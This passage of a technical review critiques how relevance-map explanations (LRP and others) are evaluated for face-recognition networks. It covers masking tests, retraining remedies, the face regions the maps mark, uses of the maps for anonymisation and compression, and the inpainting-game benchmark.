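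Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image after $k$ replacements and $f$ the score of the class that the network originally chose. The summary measure is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big) \Big\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. The AOPC is the average drop from the original score. If replacing pixels in the map's order takes the score from 10 to 6, 3 and 1, the drops are 0, 4, 7 and 9, and the AOPC is 5. If a random order gives 10, 9, 7 and 6, its AOPC is 2, which is 3 lower than the map's.

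Samek and colleagues reported this advantage over a random order for 5,040 images from each of three collections of objects and scenes. They replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7 per cent of its area, and repeated the procedure ten times because the replacement values were random. On all three collections, LRP had a larger advantage than gradient-based sensitivity or deconvolution, an older way of projecting a network's activity back onto the image. On one collection, the sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. LRP-ε did slightly better than α2β1, though nobody had tuned either for the test.

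The calculation uses only the ranking of the pixels by relevance. Doubling every relevance value would leave the curve unchanged, so a steep fall is not evidence that the values themselves are right.

### Twenty networks and 101 faces

Crawford and colleagues used masking both to check LRP on faces and to compare networks. They trained 20 VGG-16 networks, five for each combination of two pretraining datasets (ImageNet and VGGFace) and two tasks (identity and gender). The five networks in each group differed only in the random starting weights of the readout. Crawford and colleagues chose VGG-16 partly because the pooling layers in some newer designs, such as ResNet-50, cause artefacts in the relevance maps. They removed two dense layers so that the VGGFace networks would have the same architecture as the ImageNet ones.

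The faces came from VPNL-faces, a dataset of 1,515 cropped greyscale photographs of 101 people. There are 15 photographs of each person, taken at 15-degree steps from 105 degrees on one side to 105 degrees on the other. The dataset labels 44 people as male and 57 as female.

Crawford and colleagues fine-tuned the networks by freezing all the convolutional layers and fitting a new readout with either 101 outputs or two. They used 80 per cent of the images for training and 20 per cent for validation, and went through the training images 25 times. Every network ended with an accuracy above 98 per cent.

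They then computed a composite LRP map for each network and each of the 101 frontal photographs, 2,020 maps in all, and scaled the values to between −1 and 1. They ranked each photograph's pixels by the absolute value of their relevance and masked the highest-ranked ones, starting with the top few per cent and increasing the share at each step. They measured each network's accuracy on the masked photographs at every step. They do not state what value replaced the masked pixels, although this choice matters a good deal in tests of this kind.

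### Networks masked with their own maps

When the masks came from a network's own maps, accuracy fell towards chance in all four groups, and more sharply for identity than for gender. This is unsurprising, because an identity network has 100 wrong answers that could outscore the right one and a gender network has only one. Chance accuracy is also lower for identity, at about 1 per cent, compared with at least 50 per cent for gender.

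The VGGFace networks kept their accuracy under masking better than the ImageNet networks did. Crawford and colleagues measured this by the area under each masking curve, which is larger when accuracy stays high for longer, and compared the areas with an analysis of variance. The effect of pretraining was F(1, 16) = 49.6 for identity (p = 0.0000028) and F(1, 16) = 34.5 for gender (p = 0.000024). F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, so a value near 1 would mean no detectable difference.

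These F values are probably somewhat too high. Each task had ten networks, and each network contributed two areas to the analysis, one from its own maps and one from the maps of networks that differed only in their starting weights. The tests used 16 degrees of freedom, which is correct for 20 independent values, but two areas from the same network are not independent. Counting each network once could at worst halve F, and p would then be about 0.001 for identity and 0.003 for gender. The difference would still be significant, but all five networks in a group share the same pretrained weights, so it is a difference between two particular sets of features.

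Accuracy is also poorly suited to evaluating a map of one logit. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) point out that even in a linear network, removing the pixel that contributes most to the correct class may not reduce accuracy fastest, because that pixel may contribute just as much to a rival class. The forehead in the earlier three-pixel scorer is an example. Wang and Wang recommend measuring the fall in the class score instead. Crawford and colleagues report only accuracy, so their curves may understate how well the maps found the pixels that contributed most to each logit.

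### The rise at 31.6 per cent

The one exception to the steady fall in accuracy was in the ImageNet gender networks, where accuracy rose slightly when the share of masked pixels reached 31.6 per cent. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to ranking pixels by absolute value. If the largest values in a map are mostly positive, the first masks remove evidence for the correct gender and leave much of the evidence against it. With only two classes, this makes the network more likely to choose the wrong one. Larger masks also remove pixels with negative values, and some of the answers become correct again.

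Suppose, for example, that five pixels contribute 8, 6, −5, −4 and 2 to the correct gender's lead over the other. The network is right whenever this lead is above zero.

| Pixels removed | Lead, largest absolute value first | Lead, most positive first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −7 | −7 |
| 3 | −2 | −9 |
| 4 | 2 | −5 |

With the absolute ranking, the network's answer is correct at first, wrong for three steps and then correct again. With the signed ranking, it stays wrong. The correspondence is loose because the maps in the study explain a single logit rather than its lead over another, but the explanation is plausible. A second run with a signed ranking would have tested this explanation, but Crawford and colleagues don't report one.

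The rise matters beyond this group of networks because it shows that the study used "most relevant" to mean largest in absolute value. A pixel with a relevance of −5 ranks above one with a relevance of 2, even though removing it helps the network. The resulting curve tests whether the map has found influential pixels, whether they help or hurt the network. It doesn't test whether LRP got their signs right, which is mainly what LRP-0 is used in the dense layers to preserve.

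Researchers still rank pixels by either absolute or signed attribution. *Playing the network backward* (2026) and *MambaLIFT* (2026), which both propose new attribution methods, use absolute values in their pixel-flipping tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses signed values, removing pixels from highest to lowest attribution and tracking the class logit.

### The missing random mask

Any network will eventually fail if enough of the image is masked, so the masking curve needs a comparison. Crawford and colleagues show an example of a face with randomly chosen pixels masked, next to the same face masked by relevance, but they report no accuracy curve for random masking or for masking the least relevant pixels first. Their results therefore establish that accuracy falls when the highest-ranked pixels are masked, but not how much of the fall is due to the ranking.

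When masking the highest-scoring pixels lowers a network's accuracy, the relevance of those pixels could explain only a small part of the drop. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 dropped from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Accuracy can therefore fall to roughly chance level even when the masked pixels are chosen at random.

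Random masks can even look better than a real explanation. Wang and Wang masked ImageNet photographs for VGG-16, the architecture in the face study, and found that random masking initially lowered the score faster than masking by Grad-CAM, an explanation method whose maps consist of smooth blobs. They traced much of this to the shape of the masks. Masking scattered single pixels does extra damage, presumably because the photographs used to train the network contain no such speckle. When they masked random pixels within the area that Grad-CAM marked, the score fell further than with either method alone, so both the location and the scattering of the masked pixels mattered.

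LRP maps tend to be grainy, so masks made from them may cause some of this extra damage whether or not they cover the most relevant pixels. A fair control mask for a face map would have the same grain and the same number of pixels. It should probably also stay on the face, since an LRP mask can easily do more damage than a random mask with half its pixels on the background.

*Explainable Face Recognition via Improved Localization* (2025), which used a class activation method rather than LRP, shows how much a random control can change the interpretation of a masking test. Covering the top 20 per cent of each map lowered the network's confidence by 62.33 per cent on average, while covering random areas of the same size lowered it by 42.50 per cent. The maps did identify areas that mattered more than random ones, but random masking would have produced roughly two thirds of the drop.

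Crawford and colleagues also masked each network's input images using relevance maps from other networks, which serves as a partial control. In three of the four groups, maps from networks with different pretraining reduced performance less than the network's own maps did. This makes it unlikely that all masks of the same size reduce performance equally.

The missing curve also affects the comparison between VGGFace and ImageNet. Samek and colleagues treat a slow fall as the sign of a poor map, because the top-ranked pixels turned out not to matter much, while Crawford and colleagues treat it as the sign of a robust network. A slow fall is consistent with both interpretations. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared two ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture but different training. Only one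 of them still named the right class with confidence when randomly placed flat patches covered much of the image. If the VGGFace networks also withstand random masks better than the ImageNet networks, they are more robust to missing pixels in general. If they don't, LRP may rank pixels less well for them.

### Masked faces are unfamiliar images

The main objection to masking tests, which Hooker and colleagues state most directly, is that a network learns from complete photographs, and nothing in its training determines how it should respond to masked ones. Its accuracy may drop because information was lost or because the masked image is unlike those it was trained on, and the accuracy curve alone can't separate the two causes. Hooker and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 from scratch on images with a random 90 per cent of pixels replaced, and it reached 63.53 per cent accuracy, compared with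 0.5 per cent for the original network on images with the same amount of damage. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it.

The objection applies fully to the face networks, because their convolutional layers were trained on ordinary photographs and then frozen, and their readouts were trained only on intact faces.

Crawford and colleagues also do not say whether they kept the frontal photographs out of the training set. If the 80/20 split was random, the networks had trained on about 81 of the 101. A highly relevant pixel could then be part of a detail found only in that picture, such as a stray lock of hair. Even for a frontal photograph in the validation set, the training set probably included similar ones taken 15 degrees to either side. The masking curves still describe how the networks treat these images,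 but they are weaker evidence about which pixels would matter in a new photograph of the same person.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
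4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues masked the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network on the masked images. They did this for several shares of pixels between 10 and 90 per cent, training five new networks each time, and compared every method with random rankings and a simple edge detector. Because the new networks see masked pixels throughout training, accuracy should no longer fall just because the masking is unfamiliar. If it still falls sharply, the removed pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not replace. By this measure, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking on three large datasets. Only some methods that combine many noisy maps did clearly better. The researchers did not test LRP, and they caution against extending the results to methods they left out.

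However, ROAR tests a retrained network, which, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is different from the original. If a face classifier relies entirely on hair, LRP could correctly mark the hair, but a network retrained without hair could learn to use noses with hardly any loss of accuracy. ROAR would then give the LRP map a poor score even though the map was right about the original network.

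Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar ambiguity. Each example consisted of 16 numbers, of which only four depended on the label. The researchers ranked the numbers in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones on top. When the numbers were removed in that order, a linear model lost accuracy almost at once without retraining, but with retraining (ROAR) it lost none until 75 per cent of them were gone. The researchers conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking. But all 16 numbers also shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it, so the original model did depend on them. A face network might similarly use a cheek to correct for lighting, even if the cheek itself carries no information about the person's identity.

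Retraining can also leak information through the masks. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) note in *F-Fidelity* that the pattern of removed pixels may itself reveal the class. If a map marks the outline of someone's hair, cutting out the hair leaves a hole in the shape of the hairstyle, which a retrained network can learn to recognise.

The scores also depend on whether the masked pixels are scattered or clustered. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, applied ROAR to photographs of 200 bird species with two masks that contained no information about any network. With half the pixels masked, accuracy was 71 per cent if the masked pixels were scattered and 28 per cent if they formed one rectangle. Blurring a map tends to produce more compact masks, and it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce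 such side effects. Blurring cannot add information about the network, so a better score need not mean a better explanation. Wang and Wang found the opposite bias in networks that were not retrained, where masking scattered pixels does the most damage. A retrained network can fill in the scattered gaps.

F-Fidelity is designed to keep the benefit of retraining without the leak. It fine-tunes the network once, on images with randomly placed gaps that are independent of any map. The test then removes a random selection of the highest-ranked pixels, and never more in total than were missing during fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues tested this by degrading an explanation method in steps, so that they knew the correct order of quality in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that order better than earlier measures. The plain removal test sometimes scored completely random explanations above correct ones.

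Applying this to the face study would take little compute, but it would require deciding whether to retrain the frozen layers. Refitting only the readout on masked faces would leave the convolutional filters unchanged, so they would still respond to the edges of every masked region. Fine-tuning the filters as well would alter the features that the study set out to compare.

### More realistic replacements

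The other remedy is to make the masked image look more natural without changing the network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review article, flips pixels for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and fills the gaps with a simple inpainting algorithm meant to avoid visible artefacts. Masks from integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, gave the steepest initial fall but then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, images in which small changes mislead a network, and reports that masks from LRP did not produce such images.

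That is encouraging for LRP, but the ranking of methods depends on what replaces the masked pixels. Blücher and colleagues compared fills ranging from the average colour to a diffusion model that generates new content. When they replaced the most influential regions first, using patches from random training images, integrated gradients ranked above LRP and plain gradients came last. With the diffusion model, LRP came first and integrated gradients last. When they replaced the least influential regions first, the two fills swapped rankings.

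They also measured how far each design choice shifts the curve for random removal. The type of fill had the largest effect, more than twice that of the number of patches and over three times that of the choice of network. They propose running the test in both directions and using the area between the two curves. With a good map, the curve falls quickly when the most relevant regions are removed first and slowly when they are removed last. Damage that the fill does regardless of the ranking affects both curves, so it largely cancels. This combined measure ranked the methods consistently across 40 ways of removing pixels. Crawford and colleagues could have computed it from the maps they already had.

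Inpainting has a drawback with faces because a realistic fill for a missing nose is another nose, which may resemble that of another person the network can identify. The test then replaces evidence for one person with evidence for another instead of only removing it. This substitution is useful when the researcher chooses the replacement deliberately.

No standard procedure has emerged since. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) still calls deletion suspect because it produces images unlike the network's training data, and mentions generative inpainting as a possible solution. *MambaLIFT* fills the masked areas with the average colour, then repeats the test with blurred pixels to check the result. In face recognition, *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) masks by blurring, while *FAME* (2026) tests both deleting the most important pixels from an intact face and adding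 them back step by step.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises another objection, which better fills do not necessarily resolve. Deletion tests measure only the output, but a network may process a masked image using different internal computations than it used on the original. If the eyes are masked, a face network might still identify the person from the hairline, using features that had little influence on the original score. Accuracy would then stay high, and the masking curve would wrongly suggest that the eyes had not mattered.

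## Which face regions the maps mark, and how this varies between networks

Crawford and colleagues print relevance maps from five of their networks for photographs of two people. The maps show where on the face the top-ranked pixels are, whereas a masking curve shows only how many of them a network can lose before it fails. In all the maps, relevance is concentrated on recognisable parts of the face. In the VGGFace networks, more of it falls on internal features such as the eyes and nose, where patches of positive and negative relevance sit close together. More of the ImageNet networks' relevance falls on external features like the hair, especially when they classify gender.

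Crawford and colleagues describe this as a qualitative difference. They had 2,020 maps but did not measure the difference by outlining the eyes, nose and hair in each photograph and adding up the relevance inside each outline. They also scaled every map separately, so "more relevance on the hair" means more relative to that map's own peak. The published evidence for the contrast is a handful of example maps, though it may well hold for most of the 101 faces.

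### Measured shares of the face

In *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025) measured which regions their maps marked, though they did not use LRP. They used nine pretrained face matchers and 10 to 20 photographs of each of 1,000 celebrities. They made the maps by weighting the activity of early convolutional layers by gradients of the similarity between two photographs of the same person. They then used a second program to divide each photograph into 19 kinds of region, and counted how many of the highest-scoring 1 per cent of pixels fell in each.

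One of the nine matchers is a VGG-16 trained on VGGFace, like half of the Crawford networks. The table gives the percentage of pixels in each region.

| Region | VGG-16, all activated pixels | VGG-16, top 1% | Range over nine networks, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 11.2 | 21.0 | 18.6–29.7 |
| Both eyebrows | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.6–5.2 |
| Both eyes | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.4–4.5 |
| Hair | 12.8 | 8.3 | 3.2–8.3 |
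| Background | 12.7 | 8.4 | 3.8–8.4 |
| Other facial skin | 50.8 | 48.5 | 48.5–56.6 |

Large regions contain more pixels regardless of the network, so the change from the first column to the second is more informative than either column alone. In VGG-16, the nose's share nearly doubles among the top pixels, the shares of the eyes and eyebrows rise by 60 to 70 per cent, and the hair's share falls by about a third. These changes agree with the pattern in the VGGFace relevance maps. But almost half of the top pixels are on cheeks, foreheads and other skin, so "eyes and nose" does not fully describe what such a network uses. The study also did not test the claim about hair, because it did not include a network trained only on ImageNet.

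### Correlations between maps

Crawford and colleagues did use all 101 frontal photographs to measure how similar the maps of different networks are. For two networks' maps of the same photograph, $R$ and $R'$, they computed Pearson's correlation over the pixels:

$$r = \frac{\sum_p (R_p - \bar R)(R'_p - \bar R')}{\sqrt{\sum_p (R_p - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_p (R'_p - \bar R')^2}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average relevance in a map. The correlation is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if there is no linear relation between them.

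They averaged the correlations over the photographs and present the results for all pairs of networks as a matrix. Their text gives the order of the results but not the values. Networks with the same pretraining had the most similar maps. The identity and gender maps resembled each other more in the VGGFace networks than in the ImageNet networks. Among networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the readout, the maps of the ImageNet gender networks varied most.

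The pixel-by-pixel correlation between two networks' maps can be low even when both networks use the same part of the face. Suppose each map has four pixels, the first two on the eye and the last two on the cheek. One network's map is 3, −1, 0, 0 and the other's is −1, 3, 0, 0. Both maps assign a total relevance of 2 to the eye and 0 to the cheek, but their correlation is −0.78.

Differences in how coarse the maps are could affect the comparison between pretraining datasets. Crawford and colleagues observe that the first-layer filters of the VGGFace network respond to coarser patterns, and to a narrower range of colours, than those of the ImageNet network. The two types of network could therefore both mark the same eye but produce maps that differ in coarseness. Blurring the maps before correlating them, or correlating the total relevance in each region, would help separate differences in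 coarseness from differences in which regions the maps mark.

### Masks moved between networks

Crawford and colleagues also tested networks with masks borrowed from other networks, which gives another way to compare maps. If the network that supplied the map (the source) and the network tested on the masked photograph (the destination) depend on the same pixels, the borrowed mask should reduce the destination's performance as much as its own mask does. If they depend on different pixels, the borrowed mask should reduce performance less, making the area under the masking curve larger.

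The source could differ from the destination in its readout initialisation, task or pretraining dataset, or in task and dataset together.

| Difference between source and destination | Effect on the area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Readout initialisation | None detected: F(1, 16) = 1.88, p = 0.19 for identity; F(1, 16) = 0.09, p = 0.77 for gender |
| Task | None detected in any of the four groups (all p > 0.06) |
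| Pretraining dataset | Larger area in three of the four groups (all p < 0.03) |

The exception in the last row is the ImageNet gender group, where masks borrowed from VGGFace networks did not differ significantly from the ImageNet networks' own masks (p > 0.08). When masks came from networks with a different pretraining dataset, also changing the task made no detectable difference (all p > 0.92).

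The direction of these results is believable and matches the correlations. The claim that masks carry over fully between tasks is weaker than the claim that they carry over poorly between datasets, because it rests on failing to find a difference. Each group had only five networks, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate difference. Crawford and colleagues drew a source network 100 times for each destination and type of comparison, but the repeated draws can't make up for the small number of networks, since there are just four to draw from when only the initialisation differs.

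They also interpret similar p values differently. With p above 0.06, they conclude that masks carry over between tasks. With p above 0.08, they treat the ImageNet gender group as an oddity and suggest its uneven masking curve is responsible. Reporting differences in area with confidence intervals would have let readers judge both cases by the same standard.

### What the shared layers guarantee

Some of this stability follows from the design, because the convolutional layers are frozen and all ten networks with the same pretraining therefore compute identical features from a given photograph.

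The effect on the maps is easy to write down. Let $a_k(x)$ be the features that enter the readout for photograph $x$, and $w_{kc}$ the readout weights for class $c$. With LRP-0 in the readout, feature $k$ receives the relevance $a_k w_{kc}$. Below the readout, each LRP rule passes on fractions of relevance that depend only on the photograph and the frozen weights. If $s_{pk}(x)$ is the fraction of feature $k$'s relevance that ends up at pixel $p$, then

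$$R_p = \sum_k s_{pk}(x)\, a_k(x)\, w_{kc} .$$

Fine-tuning changes $w_{kc}$ and nothing else. It can alter the mixture of features, but each feature still spreads its relevance over the same pixels.

The small network with an eye, a nose and a hair pixel shows how restrictive this can be. With the z-plus rule below the readout, its first hidden unit always sends two thirds of its relevance to the eye and one third to the nose. Its second unit always sends one third to the nose and two thirds to the hair. The nose therefore receives the average of the eye and the hair, whatever the readout weights are. The maps for both identities (eye, nose, hair) fit this pattern, with 2, 2, 2 for A and −0.67, 1.67, 4 for B. Training the readout cannot produce a map with all its relevance on the nose. A real network has thousands of features and much more freedom, but its maps must still be mixtures of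 the same fixed patterns.

Agreement between readout initialisations is even less surprising. Training a single dense layer on fixed features with the usual softmax loss is a convex problem, so different random starts can't get stuck in separate local minima. Some of the agreement may also come from LRP itself, if its rules produce similar maps for different outputs.

Every network in the study had the same training photographs, so they could all learn the same spurious correlations. If someone happened to sit under a brighter lamp for all 15 pictures, all five readouts could learn to use the lighting to recognise them. The maps could therefore be stable across initialisations even if the networks depended heavily on spurious correlations, although Crawford and colleagues take the stability as a sign that they do not.

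### Two pretraining runs

The comparison between ImageNet and VGGFace has a different weakness, which more readouts would not cure. Suppose that the area under the masking curve varies between pretraining runs on the same dataset with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, and between readouts fitted to the same run with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{read}}$. With $m$ runs per dataset and $n$ readouts per run, the measured difference between the datasets has the variance

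$$\mathrm{Var} = 2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{read}}}{mn}\right).$$

For each task, the study has one run per dataset ($m = 1$) and five readouts ($n = 5$). Fitting a thousand readouts would shrink the second term almost to zero but leave the first unchanged, and $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$ can't be estimated from one run per dataset. The p values therefore support a conclusion about new readouts on these two sets of features, but not about whether another network pretrained on VGGFace would differ in the same way from another one pretrained on ImageNet.

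The two sets of weights may also differ in more than their training images. One came with the Keras software library and the other came from the Oxford group. Crawford and colleagues prepared the face photographs for both by subtracting ImageNet's average colours. Attributing the difference to the images would require several pretraining runs per dataset, with the same training recipe and matching preparation.

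### Gender and age in other networks

Lapuschkin and colleagues trained four architectures on the Adience photographs and published relevance maps for gender classification for three of them: CaffeNet, GoogleNet and VGG-16. All three identify women mainly from the hairline and eyes, and men from the lower half of the face. The most accurate gender network of each architecture started from ImageNet weights, so the relevance on the hairline fits what Crawford and colleagues saw in their ImageNet gender networks.

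The maps also differ in texture. Those of CaffeNet, the shallowest of the three networks, mark isolated details, especially on men's faces, and contain more negative relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues link the better-structured maps of the other two networks to their greater depth and accuracy. They also note that smaller filters and steps in the lowest layers make a map smoother. A map can therefore be smooth because of the architecture as well as because the network uses more of the face.

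Comparing one architecture with different starting weights avoids that problem. When GoogleNet started from random weights, its maps marked eyebrows and lips in women, and noses, chins and uncovered ears in men. After ImageNet pretraining, the relevance covered larger parts of the face. The age comparison used two VGG-16 networks, one that started from ImageNet weights and one that had also trained on the IMDB-WIKI faces. Relevance concentrated on the face in the IMDB-WIKI version, while more of it fell on backgrounds and clothing in the ImageNet version.

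This resembles the contrast between VGGFace and ImageNet, and it comes from a separate laboratory that used different photographs. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining images, because IMDB-WIKI pretraining was itself an age-estimation task. That network had been trained on more faces and had also had more training in estimating age.

The descriptions of regions again come from example maps, and the study's measurements are all accuracies. Pretraining the VGG-16 on IMDB-WIKI face images as well as ImageNet, rather than on ImageNet alone, raised its accuracy on age from 56.5 to 62.8 per cent but slightly lowered its accuracy on gender, from 92.6 to 92.2 per cent.

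One accuracy test bears on how much of the face a network uses. The Adience photographs come in two versions, one in which the faces have only been rotated until they are level, and one in which they have also been warped towards a standard layout, which tends to stretch them vertically. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks on one version and tested them on the other. A GoogleNet trained from random weights on warped faces classified gender with 87.9 per cent accuracy on warped faces and 83.5 per cent on faces that were only rotated. With ImageNet pretraining, the figures were 91.0 and 89.6 per cent.

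The pretrained network lost 1.4 points instead of 4.4. A network that depends on a few isolated details should lose more points when those details move or change shape, so the result is consistent with the maps. The evidence is indirect, because pretraining could also make each feature less sensitive to stretching without enlarging the area that the network uses.

### Expressions

Arbabzadah and colleagues (2016) give similar evidence for expressions. They explain the happiness scores for photographs of one woman and one man, each shown happy and sad. In the happy pictures, the relevance falls on the smile and teeth, the dimples in the cheeks and the outline of the eyebrows. They checked this by covering parts of a face. Covering the mouth lowered the happiness score in both networks they tried, and covering the eyes sometimes raised it. This is a good check, but it involves only one person's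 face.

Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition*, measured the regions on thousands of images. They trained an 18-layer network to detect eight facial movements that can indicate pain, such as lowering the brows. For each movement, they drew a box around the part of the face where it occurs and calculated the share of positive relevance inside the box:

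$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{inside}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

Rieger and colleagues averaged this share over correctly classified images, separately for each facial movement in three datasets. Only 6 of the 23 averages were above 0.5, and they ranged from 0.20 to 0.74, the highest being for wrinkling the nose. The network's accuracy compared well with earlier systems', so they conclude that a network can be accurate while depending on the wrong parts of the image.

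A value of 0.5 is hard to judge without knowing how large the box is. If the box covers a tenth of the image, half of the relevance inside it means relevance is nine times as dense inside as outside. If it covers half of the image, the density is the same inside and outside. Rieger and colleagues report no such baseline. A low value could also come from the LRP rules rather than from the network.

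Their example maps, however, differ even for the same network and class. For correctly detected brow-lowering, some maps have most of their relevance around the brows, while others have it on the white background at the bottom of the picture. Someone choosing two or three pictures to print could have illustrated either conclusion, which is a reason for caution about the region findings that rest on chosen faces.

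### Using the maps to anonymise or compress faces

Crawford and colleagues suggest two uses for relevance maps. One is to anonymise a database of faces by blurring or masking the most relevant pixels, so that networks fail to identify people while the pictures change as little as possible. The other is to save storage by keeping the most relevant pixels sharp and compressing the rest.

The paper's own results suggest that anonymising a database with these masks would be difficult. The masks lost much of their effect between networks with different pretraining, and a person anonymising a database usually doesn't know which network others will run on it. Masks made for identity also worked against gender classification, and vice versa, so hiding who someone is would tend to damage gender classification as well. This is a drawback if the database has to remain useful for research.

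The closest later test of the idea, by Borsukiewicz and colleagues, used their activation maps instead of LRP. They blacked out the pixels ranked highest in one face matcher's maps and measured how far the similarity between two photographs of the same person fell in all nine matchers. Masking 1 per cent of the pixels this way lowered the similarity by 0.115 on average, compared with 0.029 for random pixels. The drop was about nine times as large as for random pixels when they masked 0.1 per cent, but only twice as large at 10 per cent.

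The masks worked on all nine matchers, although these differed in architecture, training data and loss function. The effect was largest in the network that supplied the maps, followed by one with the same architecture. This is more encouraging than the Crawford result, but the two are compatible because all the matchers had been trained on faces. Masks may transfer reasonably well among face-trained networks but poorly between those and networks pretrained on general objects. However, the random control was weak because its pixels could fall on the background.

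After a fall of 0.115, a typical pair would still score around 0.36, because the average similarity before masking was about 0.46 for women and 0.48 for men. *Facial Identity Anonymization via Intrinsic and Extrinsic Attention Distraction* (Kuang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counts two pictures as a match above 0.30 or 0.35 when testing with ArcFace, a widely used matcher. By that standard, many masked faces would remain identifiable. The best place for a mask also changes from picture to picture. For one person, the nose's share of the top 1 per cent ranged from 4 to 44 per cent, so a single mask per person would often miss the best place.

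A more basic problem is that a network can learn to recognize altered faces. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) describes networks trained on faces blurred with YouTube's tool, which picked the right person out of 40 more than half of the time, compared with 1 in 40 by guessing. A new network could also be trained on faces masked using relevance maps, and Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest that it could recover a good deal of information from the remaining pixels.

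Kuang and colleagues compute a Grad-CAM explanation map in the last convolutional layer of a face network and alter the features there until the map for the most likely identities falls to zero. A generative network then draws a new face from the altered features, with an appearance and facial layout borrowed from other people. The result is a complete face, whereas blurring can damage a picture so much that software no longer detects a face in it.

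*Learning based Facial Image Compression with Semantic Fidelity Metric* (2018) used sensitivity to guide compression before Crawford and colleagues proposed using relevance. The method divides a face into blocks and uses gradients to decide which blocks need finer detail. The area around the eyes has large gradients, so it gets smaller blocks. Recording the block sizes takes up 5 to 10 per cent of the compressed data.

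Wang and Ballé (2026), in *FaceNet versus VGG Features in Wasserstein Distortion for Face Image Compression*, compared features from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet with features from a FaceNet model trained on faces, as guides to what a compressed face should preserve. They used each set of features to compress 20 photographs to the same average size, and eight people judged which version looked more like the original. The judges chose the FaceNet version in 72.5 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 56.9 to 87.5).

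In the compressed pictures, eyes, mouths and glasses often came out blurred or doubled with ImageNet features. Face-trained features kept their outlines sharper, but the skin lost its texture. This fits the idea that face-trained networks respond more to internal facial features, but the networks also differ in architecture, and Wang and Ballé did not equalise the weight of the two networks' features in the calculation. They computed no relevance maps and ran no recognition network on the compressed faces, so the storage half of the Crawford proposal still lacks a direct test.

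## Tests in which the decisive region is known in advance

Nobody can check whether a relevance map of an ordinary photograph is correct, because nobody knows which pixels the network used. Human judgement doesn't settle the question, since a network may recognise someone by details that people overlook. Comparing photographs of two different people doesn't settle it either, because their noses, brows, jaws and skin all differ, and the network could have told them apart by any or several of these.

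An experimenter can know the decisive region in advance by creating the only difference between two photographs. If the photographs are identical except for the nose, a network that tells them apart must be responding to pixels in the nose, and a map of the pixels it uses to do so should mark the nose. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, built a benchmark on this idea and called it the inpainting game, because a generative model redraws the chosen region.

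### How the inpainting game works

The game tests face matchers rather than identity classifiers. Each item has three images: a probe (the face being examined), a mate (another photograph of the same person) and a nonmate (someone else). The nonmate is a synthetic face made by redrawing one region of the mate's photograph, so only that region can distinguish the two.

Williford and colleagues started with 561 photographs of 95 people from the IJB-C face dataset. They fitted a 3D face model to each photograph to outline eight regions: the cheeks and jaw, the mouth, the nose, each eye, the eyebrows, and the left and right halves of the face. They redrew every region in every photograph to make 4,488 altered images, from which they formed 3,648 triplets.

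The networks still identified most of the redrawn faces as the same person, so the benchmark filters its triplets for each network. Each probe also has an altered version with the same region redrawn. A triplet stays in a network's test only if the network matches the original probe to the mate and the altered probe to the nonmate, and both matches pass a threshold set to allow one false match in 10,000. For one network, a ResNet-101, this left 543 triplets of 84 people.

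The filter ensures that the network responds to the redrawn region. It also removes 85 per cent of the triplets for ResNet-101 and leaves each network with a different set. Scores are therefore comparable between explanation methods on the same network, but less so between networks.

### Scoring a map by changing the identity

A simple score would be the share of a map's brightest pixels that fall inside the redrawn region. Williford and colleagues decided against scoring location alone, because the pixels inside a region don't all matter equally. A map shouldn't lose points for leaving out a patch of the nose that the network ignores. Their procedure has four steps:

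1. The explanation method receives the triplet and produces a map of the probe. It has no access to the altered probe.
2. The software marks every pixel above some threshold and copies those pixels from the altered probe into the original.
3. The network compares this blended face with the mate and the nonmate. If it now chooses the nonmate, the map has found enough of the pixels that matter.
4. The software lowers the threshold and repeats the test.

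Copying a pixel from outside the redrawn region has no effect, because the two versions of the probe are identical there, so it counts as a false alarm. The score is the share of triplets in which the identity has flipped by the time false alarms reach 1 or 5 per cent of the unchanged pixels. Without this limit, a map that marked the whole face would get a perfect score.

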